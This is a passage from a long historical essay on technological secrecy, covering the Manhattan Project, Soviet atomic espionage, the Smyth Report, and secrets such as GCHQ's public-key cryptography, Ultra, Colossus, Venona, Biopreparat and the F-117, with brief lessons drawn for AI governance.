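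The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord dated this to 1940, but the best-known case is from early 1942. The young physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on fission, found almost nothing, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

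### The workforce and the Axis

In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the effort to build the bomb and told Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, that it required "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that a secret project existed. They had to keep this deep secret while hiring more people than live in many cities.

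General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, relied on compartmentalisation, the rule that people should learn only what their own job requires. His staff divided factory blueprints so that no one person could tell what a plant was for. They split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could guess the purpose.

The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about 500,000 in total because so many workers left and were replaced. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon, according to the historian of science Steven Shapin in *Loose Talk* (2021). That would be about 1,250 people if he meant the peak workforce, or about 5,000 if he meant everyone the project ever employed.

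The rule was looser for the people who knew the most secrets. Oppenheimer, the scientific director, told Groves that technical progress was impossible unless scientists could talk freely across specialities, and he held regular colloquia at Los Alamos. Two of the most useful Soviet spies were physicists there.

Bush also used employment to keep scientists quiet. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions, but Bush overruled it. Newspapers and journals had already speculated about uranium, so scientists outside the project could talk about it freely, while those inside would be under oath and observation. Bush wrote that if a bomb began to look imminent, it might be best to bring "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge into the project.

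On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein describes "copious leaks" from the project, some of them huge, at a time when American journalists were far more cooperative than they later became. Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked out for themselves what the Americans were doing, and that any technical person could.

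The Axis powers seem to have learned little. American investigators found no German or Japanese spying on the project during the war, only some "suspicious indications". Their failure to find any is weak evidence, because the same investigators missed the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. But the German programme stayed small after 1942, which would be surprising if German leaders had known how much the Americans were spending.

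### Congress and the public

Project leaders had a practical reason to fear Congress more than Germany. Wellerstein points out that the Germans probably could not have stopped the project even if they had learned about it, but legislators could have cut off its funding or forced a public debate.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists five men as responsible for broad policy from late 1941: Bush, Harvard's president James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Only Wallace held elected office. Harry Truman, who succeeded him as vice president, learned the secret only when he became president on Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Most of the scientists had no say in policy either, because Bush told them not to discuss or suggest it.

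American officials at first funded the bomb project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. In 1944, worried that the work was going too slowly, they decided it needed its own funds. Stimson, Marshall and Bush met the leaders of the House of Representatives and asked them to approve the money, hide it in the military budget and discourage questions. They got $800 million under the heading "expediting production", equal to more than two-fifths of the $1.83 billion the project had spent by the end of August 1945.

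Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter, described the episode in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She found no questions about the item in the floor debate records. An hour before his briefing, one senator got a phone call instructing him not to tell even his staff where he was going. When a congressman told a journalist about the money, House Speaker Sam Rayburn took the journalist aside and appealed to his patriotism, and the story never ran.

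Edmondson's account calls for some caution. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns and Money, 2024) reported that the historian Barton Bernstein complained that her newspaper article contained errors and mostly repeated what historians already knew. Rayburn's anecdote also rests on his own later telling. But a separate count by Groves supports the main point. As the bomb neared completion, he found that seven of the more than 500 members of Congress had officially heard about it.

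A few others noticed that something was going on. Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about the project, and Stimson persuaded him to leave it alone. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard that scientists were "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the budget and raise his concerns publicly unless somebody told him more.

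By then Congressman Engel knew that something was being kept from him, though not what it was, and this gave him something to bargain with. Secretary of War Stimson still refused to explain, and Engel eventually gave way, but he and a handful of colleagues were allowed to tour Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium.

Officials expected to have to account for the money afterwards, which may have affected how they thought about using the bomb. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard was not neutral, since he opposed the bombing and Byrnes had kept his petition against it from reaching the president. Still, the remark illustrates a real risk of hidden spending, because legislators who might have refused the money in advance can only ask for results later.

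Some writers trace later American government secrecy to this arrangement. The journalist Tim Weiner called the 1944 item the first instance of the "black budget", the secret spending that grew during the Cold War. The historian Garry Wills went further in *Bomb Power* (2010) and saw the whole project as the model for later covert government, although a Federation of American Scientists review found his thesis not always clear or consistent. The bomb project did come first, but it is harder to show that there would have been less secrecy later without it.

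### The Soviet Union

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the bomb project's security can teach AI developers, suggests that the effort to keep Congress ignorant may have helped Soviet spies by drawing attention away from them. After the war, Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal people. The spies also had an easier time because the FBI and Army intelligence, which shared the security work, disliked each other, and because many of the scientists the project needed had communist sympathies or friends.

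The most important Soviet sources were a British official and three people who worked at Los Alamos. John Cairncross was private secretary to a minister in London. Klaus Fuchs was a refugee from Germany who came to America with the British team. Theodore Hall was an American physicist who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19, and David Greenglass was a machinist. Ord gives these dates for what they and others passed on:

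| Date | Source | What the Soviet Union learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Cairncross | A summary of the British MAUD report, which judged a uranium bomb practicable |
| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Probably Fuchs | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb |
| October 1944 | Hall | A description of the implosion bomb |
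| September 1945 | Greenglass | Details of parts of the implosion mechanism |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

Some of the dates are uncertain. The National Counterintelligence Center says that Fuchs first passed on information about the bomb in June 1945. Ord writes elsewhere that Moscow learned in March 1945 that implosion could be useful, which is hard to reconcile with his date for Hall.

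The MAUD report was only two months old when Cairncross sent his summary to Soviet intelligence. Lyman Briggs, the American official in charge of uranium research, had filed his copy without showing it to his scientists, so Soviet intelligence may have known the report's conclusions before those scientists did. By the end of the war the spies had delivered thousands of pages, although they made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees. American agents caught Soviet informants at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945.

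When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew. Stalin had known more about the bomb than Truman did while Truman was vice president.

Ord reports a common estimate that spies saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favoured two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about the plutonium route in 1943 instead of after Hiroshima. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thought it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubted that the intelligence saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received so laboriously, but he accepted that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

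These are informed judgements, since nobody can test how the programme would have gone without Fuchs. All of them are compatible with the view that the Soviet Union had the physicists and engineers to build a bomb within a few years anyway. But a few years can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but backed one in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

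### What Hiroshima gave away

The most valuable secret, for governments without spies and even for some with them, was that a bomb could be made at all. Early estimates of what a bomb would require differed enormously. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin calculated that it would need tons of uranium. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, thought a pound or two of the right kind would be enough. Niels Bohr said nobody could produce the material without turning the United States into one huge factory. The MAUD report estimated that a production plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times as much.

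Ord compared the decision to fund a bomb project to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that spends too little, or spends money on something impossible, gets nothing back. If a bomb would be worth five times its cost, a government that sees a 10% chance of success should expect to get back only half of what it spends, so it should keep its money. Once it knows that the bomb works, the same project looks worth funding.

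In 1942 Germany's leaders gave nuclear work low priority, although they could have paid for a much larger programme. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. Ord thought German leaders would very likely have expanded the nuclear programme if they had had good information about what the Americans were doing. More money might not have been enough to build a bomb, because so many of Germany's best physicists had fled the Nazis.

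By August 1945 Stalin had received spy reports for nearly four years, but his bomb programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943. According to Holloway, the spies would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to them. Stalin expanded the programme at once after Hiroshima. The city's destruction showed that the bomb worked, without his having to trust agents' reports that might be mistaken or planted.

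### The Smyth Report

A few days later, the US government published much more. Groves had commissioned the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth to write an official account of the project, and Truman approved its release after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Smyth Report explained how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion and other details. By the end of 1946 it had sold more than 103,000 copies.

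Groves wanted publication despite his concern for security. One argument for it was that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and another was that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also wanted a clear line between what thousands of departing employees could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. He feared that without one, a stream of disclosures would start "a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

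Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union gained from the report. Ord thought it mainly confirmed what spies had already supplied. Gordin thought Groves's critics were more right than wrong, because the report served as a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of Soviet engineers. Both may be correct, because publishing a secret can help a rival that already has it share it with its own workers. Only a small circle of Soviet scientists could read the stolen papers, but anyone could read the published report.

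The first version of the report mistakenly included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. Officials removed the sentence from the next version, but within months Soviet scientists had compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion and realised that the subject must be important.

### Why ideas were not enough

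Despite the spies and the published history, the bomb spread slowly. Ord gives these years for the first fission and fusion bombs (fusion bombs, or hydrogen bombs, are far more powerful):

| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

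The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the Soviet Union first tested a true fusion bomb in 1955. Even if 1955 is used as the date, the Soviet Union was only three years behind the United States on the fusion bomb, compared with four on the fission bomb.

Britain's experience suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain tested its first weapon three years after the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union obtained the design much sooner than the five years that the Seitz task force later guessed an average secret would last, but it still needed until 1949 to build the industry and test a weapon.

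The Nth Country experiment, the Livermore laboratory's test of what outsiders could design from open sources, supports the same conclusion. It began in 1964, the year China became the fifth country with a bomb, and was named for whichever country might be next. The three physicists who took part had recently finished their doctorates. They rejected the simpler kind of bomb used at Hiroshima as too easy and chose implosion, the design the Smyth Report had left out. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing and Livermore staff calculated the result. They finished in less than three years, and officials later told them that their bomb would probably have worked.

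The experiment seriously weakened the idea that keeping the design secret could stop the bomb from spreading, but it did not show that three physicists could make one. They never had to obtain plutonium, cast explosives or build anything, and the laboratory's calculations replaced physical tests. They could also draw on twenty years of published physics, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

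The experiment left out the work that took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Oak Ridge took 60% of the spending, and Hanford, which made plutonium in Washington state, took 20%. Los Alamos took 4%, and research and development elsewhere took another 4%. The United States spent about ten times as much on the two production sites as on all research and development.

Access to uranium was another constraint. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Soviet troops found uranium in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, estimated that it brought forward his first production reactor by about a year, which is as much time as all the spying saved by the lower estimates.

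According to Shapin, Wellerstein concluded from this history that export controls on hard-to-make components, diplomacy and treaties did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than keeping information secret did. Facts are easy to hide and to pass on, but it is hard to do either with thousands of tons of ore and the factories to process it.

Ideas and materials are partly linked, though, because a good idea can reduce the material a country needs. The Soviet Union had too little high-quality ore to enrich enough uranium quickly, so learning about plutonium gave it a way around the Allied hold on the ore supply. Budgets also understate the importance of ideas, as Ord acknowledged, because brilliant physicists were scarce but cheap to employ. The German programme did not try the most efficient arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived.

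After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got the gas centrifuge to work. It enriches uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods and is easier to hide. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. The need for enormous factories had been a barrier in 1945 partly because nobody yet knew a better method.

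### How far the case carries over

Ord wrote his history for people thinking about AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, but he warned them not to rely on it as a guide. Governments built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, while companies or universities may develop the newer technologies, which have many peaceful uses. Even a second attempt at the bomb under the same conditions might have turned out differently. He also noted that only the Soviet Union had great success at nuclear spying, perhaps because some educated people in the West supported communism and were willing to help.

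Ord nevertheless drew one firm lesson for AI. Some people had proposed building more powerful systems first and working on safety just before they became dangerous. He objected that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak in roughly two months to two years, so rivals would be close behind and there would be almost no time for safety work.

The first half of this argument fits his evidence better than the second. The main ideas did leak at about that rate, but the Americans still had the only atomic bombs for four years, because a rival that had the ideas still had to build reactors and factories. Whether an AI developer loses its lead after a leak therefore depends on what else its rivals lack. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly argues that stolen ideas matter most if progress comes from a few abstract insights, and less if it comes from applying known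 methods with far more computing power.

Other researchers also disagree about what the bomb teaches. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagreed about secrecy. Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign and credited him with limited or ambiguous success at best. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

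Hatz defended comparing AI with nuclear technology against critics who say the two are too different. In her view, the comparison can supply useful concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires a close match. This is reasonable, but her review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which leaves out writers who considered the parallel and dropped it. The 43 works she reviewed also draw on the same history, so they aren't 43 separate cases.

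She lists differences that bear directly on secrecy: AI is software, private companies do most of the work, and outsiders find it harder to detect than a uranium plant. Some of the works she reviewed propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. But in one of them, Girish Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has no direct nuclear parallel. Fuchs could give Moscow a description of the bomb but not the plutonium, whereas anyone who copies the weights has the finished model.

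## Which technologies stayed secret for years, and why?

Soviet spies had the main ideas behind the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. But governments have kept codebreaking machines, other weapons programmes and mathematical methods secret for a decade or more, sometimes with thousands of people involved. These cases are evidence against the claim that secrecy cannot last, although in some of them the government lost the advantage it was protecting even while it kept the secret.

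### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret information used to scramble and unscramble the messages. Armed forces had to distribute and guard vast numbers of keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought a shared secret was obviously necessary.

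Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone laboratories. It proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it. Only the receiver could subtract the noise, because only he knew what he had added, so the caller needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could in principle be protected in a similar way, though his proof relied on tables far too large to build.

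Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. A colleague described the problem to him one afternoon, and he solved it at home that evening, as he told Chalkdust in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient chooses two prime numbers and sends out only their product. Anyone can scramble a message with the product, but unscrambling it requires the primes, and working them out from the product is impractically slow if the primes are large enough.

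In a toy example with the primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The recipient divides the cube of 13 by 5, which leaves a remainder of 2, and divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders when divided by 5 and 3 is 7.

Academics soon caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, more than six years after Ellis's paper. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described their version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks described his. Malcolm Williamson, a third GCHQ mathematician, had found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, but he didn't write it up until August 1976, long after he thought of it. Diffie and Hellman published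 the same method that November.

GCHQ made little use of its head start. It told allied agencies about Cocks's method but decided that the method would need special hardware, run slowly and cost too much. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that people were still only considering possible applications, according to an NSA document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange.

Schneier concluded in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never understood the significance of their mathematics. The journalist Duncan Campbell agreed, and reported in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that a leading American designer of arms control equipment first learned of the idea from *Scientific American*. By 1986 the United States had put RSA into monitoring devices around a Soviet nuclear test site. Cocks thinks GCHQ was right about the cost, which is plausible for the computers of 1973, but cost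 does not explain why an ally's weapons engineers had to get the idea from a magazine.

GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography in December 1997 because Cocks was about to give a public talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions. Rumours had circulated among academics for years. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis admitted only that "you did more with it than we did", according to *Crypto Wars* in The Irish Times. GCHQ hid for almost 28 years that it had been first, but its monopoly on the ideas lasted about six years at most.

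### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect cash machines, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The designers knew of a powerful unpublished attack on ciphers, which researchers later rediscovered and called differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES combines a message with the key by flipping the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. The same bits flip in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. For example, 1100 and 1010 differ in the second and third places. A key of 0111 turns them into 1011 and 1101, which differ in the same places. DES then passes the bits through scrambling tables. If a table turns one difference into another unusually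 often, the attacker can trace a likely path through the whole cipher and work out parts of the key.

The IBM team chose tables that made such paths unlikely. Coppersmith, a member of the team, published the rules they had followed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). One rule was that at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference could produce the same difference in the output. IBM had published the cipher but kept these rules secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

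This was a shallow secret, since cryptographers could see that IBM was withholding its reasons. Many suspected a deliberate weakness, and some researchers worked out several of the rules from the tables. Even so, the attack took about 15 years to appear in public. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith had told them about IBM's earlier work shortly before their book went to press.

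The attack barely threatens DES, because it needs about 160 trillion chosen messages. It worked far better against ciphers like FEAL, whose designers had presumably never heard of it. As far as outsiders know, only the United States had the method until the late 1980s. Whether the NSA used it to read anyone's messages is not public.

### Ultra and Colossus

Ultra was the intelligence Britain got from breaking German ciphers, especially those of the Enigma machine, at Bletchley Park. Tens of thousands of people worked on Ultra or related deception operations, yet most of the world heard nothing about it until 1974.

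In *Policing the Past* (2004), the historian Richard Aldrich described how British officials kept their wartime codebreaking secret. GCHQ wanted to use the same methods against future enemies. It also feared that Germans would blame broken codes and claim they had not really lost, as many had done with stories of betrayal after 1918. Locking up or burning British records was not enough, because the Allies had captured huge numbers of German ones. Historians who compared the two sides' records might notice that Allied commanders had reacted faster than any spy's report could explain.

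The officials therefore told the official war historians about Ultra but ordered them not to reveal it. They also vetted memoirs, including Churchill's. As late as 1968 they made the author of a book on naval intelligence remove every reference to Ultra, and the book went on sale with asterisks marking the gaps.

Public inattention gave this effort some help. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, pointed out that a French intelligence officer, Gustave Bertrand, revealed most of the story in a 1973 book. Hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed, because the book was in French. A year later, *The Ultra Secret*, by the former RAF officer Frederick Winterbotham, caused a sensation.

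John Cairncross, the official who told Moscow about the MAUD report, later worked at Bletchley Park and gave Soviet intelligence decrypted German messages. British officials hid the codebreaking from their own citizens for nearly 30 years, even though the Soviet Union, Britain's most likely future enemy, already knew about it.

Colossus was an electronic machine that Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, built to help break another German cipher. The first one was working by December 1943, nearly two years before the American ENIAC, which most people came to regard as the first electronic computer. The computer scientist Brian Randell, who interviewed the builders, recounted in *The COLOSSUS* (1980) that the team built the machine from panels so small that the people wiring them could not tell what the circuits were for. When Flowers and a colleague visited the ENIAC team in 1945,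 they could not mention that they had already built such a machine.

After the war Britain destroyed eight of the ten Colossus machines, but GCHQ kept using the technology until the early 1960s, according to Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer*. In 1972 Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to release information about Colossus. Heath refused because the operation "still has important current implications", Ward (2013) reported in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*.

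The government relaxed the secrecy around Colossus in stages. According to *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams, 2018), the Cabinet Office gave Randell permission in July 1975 to interview the engineers and write a paper, subject to its clearance. That October it released a set of photographs. Much of the archive was still classified in January 2024, according to The Record's article *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*.

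Secrecy did not preserve a British lead in computing. The ENIAC team knew nothing about Colossus and announced its own machine in 1946. Britain still benefited somewhat from the people involved, several of whom went on to build post-war computers. Max Newman, who had specified what Colossus should do, helped start the computer project at Manchester University.

### Venona and Biopreparat

In 1943 the US Army began trying to read intercepted Soviet telegrams, a project later called Venona. Soviet clerks encrypted them with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses the same sheet twice. But the makers of the pads had produced duplicate sheets in 1942, so American codebreakers could compare messages encrypted with the same numbers. From 1946 they read parts of messages about Soviet spies, which helped identify Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg.

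Moscow learned of the codebreaking in the late 1940s. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the same building as the codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, received briefings from 1949. The American government did not release the decrypts to the public until 1995, although a few books had described the project in the 1980s. Prosecutors in the spy trials could not use the decrypts, which were the best evidence, so for decades people could argue in good faith that Rosenberg was innocent.

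Even if the Soviet Union changed its codes, the Americans could still work on the telegrams they had already copied, and they did so until 1980. Officials' one reasonable argument for continued secrecy was that Moscow knew about the project but not exactly which messages the Americans had read. That argument became much weaker as the spies involved retired or died.

The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat's weapons work from foreign governments as well as its own citizens. It set up Biopreparat soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and presented it as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's institutes developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. Many of its tens of thousands of employees knew only the cover story.

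Western governments had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this believable. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, defected to Britain. The British and American governments raised his account with Soviet leaders in private, so the public learned little for several more years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the weapons programme in much more detail.

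The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Nuclear programmes are harder to disguise, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that international inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. In those cases, somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

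It is hard to say what advantage the Soviet Union gained from Biopreparat. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so there was no American program to compete with, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

### The F-117 stealth aircraft

The F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed mainly to avoid radar. It first flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the US Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988, when it released one blurred photograph. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had already announced in 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that radar could hardly detect, so what the Air Force kept secret was this particular aircraft, its shape and how many there were.

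Thousands of people at Lockheed and in the Air Force worked on the F-117 stealth fighter. Pilots flew it only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. When one crashed in a California forest in 1986, guards sealed off the area and officials refused to say what had crashed. By then the press was writing about a stealth fighter it called the F-19. A toy company sold a model of it with smooth curves, which looked nothing like the flat panels of the real aircraft. The Air Force eventually ended the secrecy by choice, because it wanted to fly the aircraft in daylight and include it in ordinary planning.

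The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted much longer than the secret. No other country had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China's J-20 in 2017. Secrecy can explain only a little of this lead, because Lockheed based its radar calculations partly on a book that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in 1962. The Soviet Union had the theory first but did not put the same computing, materials and money into using it.

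### Greek fire

From the late seventh century, Byzantine ships sprayed enemies with a burning liquid that later writers called Greek fire. The chronicler Theophanes, writing more than a century afterwards, credited it to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria. In the tenth century, the emperor Constantine VII advised his son to tell any foreigner who asked for the weapon that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor. He added that fire from heaven had killed an official who took a bribe to hand it over. These legends are good evidence that the court regarded the weapon as a state secret.

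Around 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes the Byzantines used to spray Greek fire, along with a supply of the liquid, but no surviving source mentions them using either. The historian Alex Roland argued in 1992 that the Byzantines had divided the knowledge so that no single captive could reveal the whole system. The Bulgarians may also have lacked practice with a dangerous machine. The Byzantine monopoly was narrower than in legend, because Arab forces had their own oil-based fire weapons.

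The Byzantines seem to have stopped using Greek fire by 1204, when crusaders captured Constantinople. A secret known to very few people can be lost when they die, and historians still don't know the exact recipe for Greek fire, though the main ingredient was probably crude oil.

### What the long-lived secrets have in common

| Technology | Hidden from | Who knew | How long | How it ended | Did the holder keep its lead? |
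|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Everyone outside GCHQ and its allies | A small group of specialists | 27 years (1970–97) | GCHQ disclosed it | No, academics had published the methods by 1977 |
| Ultra | Germany, then the public | Tens of thousands, including Soviet agents | About 30 years after the war | Insiders' books | Yes, during the war |
| Colossus | The public and foreign engineers | Its builders and users, mostly only in part | 32 years (1943–75) | Britain released photographs | Not in computing |
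| Differential cryptanalysis | Other cryptographers | An IBM team and an unknown number at the NSA | About 15 years (1974 to the late 1980s) | Independent discovery | Apparently, until then |
| F-117 | The public and foreign armed forces | Thousands | 7 years (1981–88) | The Air Force announced it | Yes, for decades |
| Biopreparat | Foreign governments and the public | Tens of thousands, many only in part | About 15 years (to 1989) | Defection | There was no race |
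| Venona | The American public, and briefly Moscow | Codebreakers, some officials and Soviet agents | 52 years from the public (1943–95) | The US released the decrypts | In part, because old messages stayed readable |
| Greek fire | Foreign powers | Unknown, probably few | Centuries | The Byzantines stopped using it | In part |

Most of these technologies worked out of sight. A codebreaker's target doesn't notice the codebreaking, and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. Corona, the early spy satellite, operated where few people could see it. The F-117 was harder to hide because pilots had to fly it, and it stayed secret for the shortest time of any technology in the table.

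Secrets are easier to keep in a small group, but Ultra and Biopreparat both stayed secret for years with large ones. Grimes's formula for leaks gives a group of 10,000 people about a 69% chance of exposure over 29 years, so Ultra needed some luck to stay secret that long, but not an extraordinary amount. Compartmentalisation probably mattered more than group size, since most people at Bletchley Park or in a Biopreparat institute could have revealed only a fragment of the secret.

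Commercial demand may explain why GCHQ lost its lead much faster than IBM and the NSA did. Businesses with networked computers needed a way to exchange keys, and a professor who found one could expect fame and perhaps a valuable patent. Far fewer people had a reason to look for new ways to break ciphers. But this is only one pair of cases, and open research on cryptography was also growing quickly in those years.

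Severe penalties are a weaker explanation. British codebreakers could go to prison for talking and Soviet scientists risked worse, but possible execution did not deter the Manhattan Project's spies. Loyalty seems to have mattered at least as much in Britain. Randell found that many of his interviewees had deliberately tried to forget their wartime work.

Some secrets also lasted because rivals who knew them had no reason to tell anyone. The Soviet government gained nothing by announcing that the Americans had read its telegrams, or that it had an agent at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments stayed quiet about Pasechnik because they wanted Soviet leaders to cooperate. In each case, the public found out long after secrecy had stopped keeping the technology from the rival.

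Like the scandals that Grimes used, the table leaves out secrets that are still intact, so it can't show how often secrets last this long. The history of public-key cryptography may contain one that is still intact. In the early 1980s Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell suspected that Inman was thinking of the British work, which GCHQ had probably shared with the NSA, but nobody outside the agency has been able to check.

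## Does secrecy speed up or slow down a technology?

GCHQ invented public-key cryptography before any academic did, but academics and companies did much more with it. If secrecy often slows development in this way, a government that hides a technology may lose more by holding back its own scientists than it gains by keeping rivals ignorant. Yet the CIA secretly developed the first American spy satellite after the more open Air Force had refused to pay for serious work on it.

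### Bohr and Teller on openness

The physicist Niels Bohr, who tried without success to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in nuclear openness, thought that secrecy suited dictatorships better than democracies. In 1970 a member of the Defense Science Board's task force on secrecy cited Bohr's view, expressed soon after the war, that an open society should see openness as one of its strongest weapons. The task force did not name the member, but it may have been Edward Teller, who had worked at Bohr's institute in the 1930s and campaigned against secrecy for decades.

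In a 1996 interview, *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalled Bohr telling him, Szilard and other physicists around 1939 that secrecy "never worked and never will work". Bohr did not convince them, but they could not keep the work secret anyway, because Joliot-Curie in Paris went on publishing.

Teller argued that secrecy harms a democracy more than a dictatorship. In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, Teller (1973) wrote that many of the best American scientists avoided secret military research, while Soviet scientists were less reluctant because of pressure, prestige and money. He also thought secrecy had little benefit. Feinberg, in *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S*, reported that Teller told a Harvard audience in 1963 that the Russians probably knew all American secrets, including those the Americans would discover in the next few years. He still wanted to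 keep blueprints and the locations of weapons secret.

Edward Teller was more confident that secrecy slowed American nuclear weapons work than his evidence justified. According to *Edward Teller in the Public Arena* (Brown and May, 2004), he maintained that the Soviet Union led in nuclear weapons because American work on them was so secret, and that the United States led in less secret fields. But Soviet weapons work was at least as secret. Brown and May, two former directors of the Livermore laboratory who had often opposed him, added that he tended to judge the Soviet Union ahead in military technology generally.

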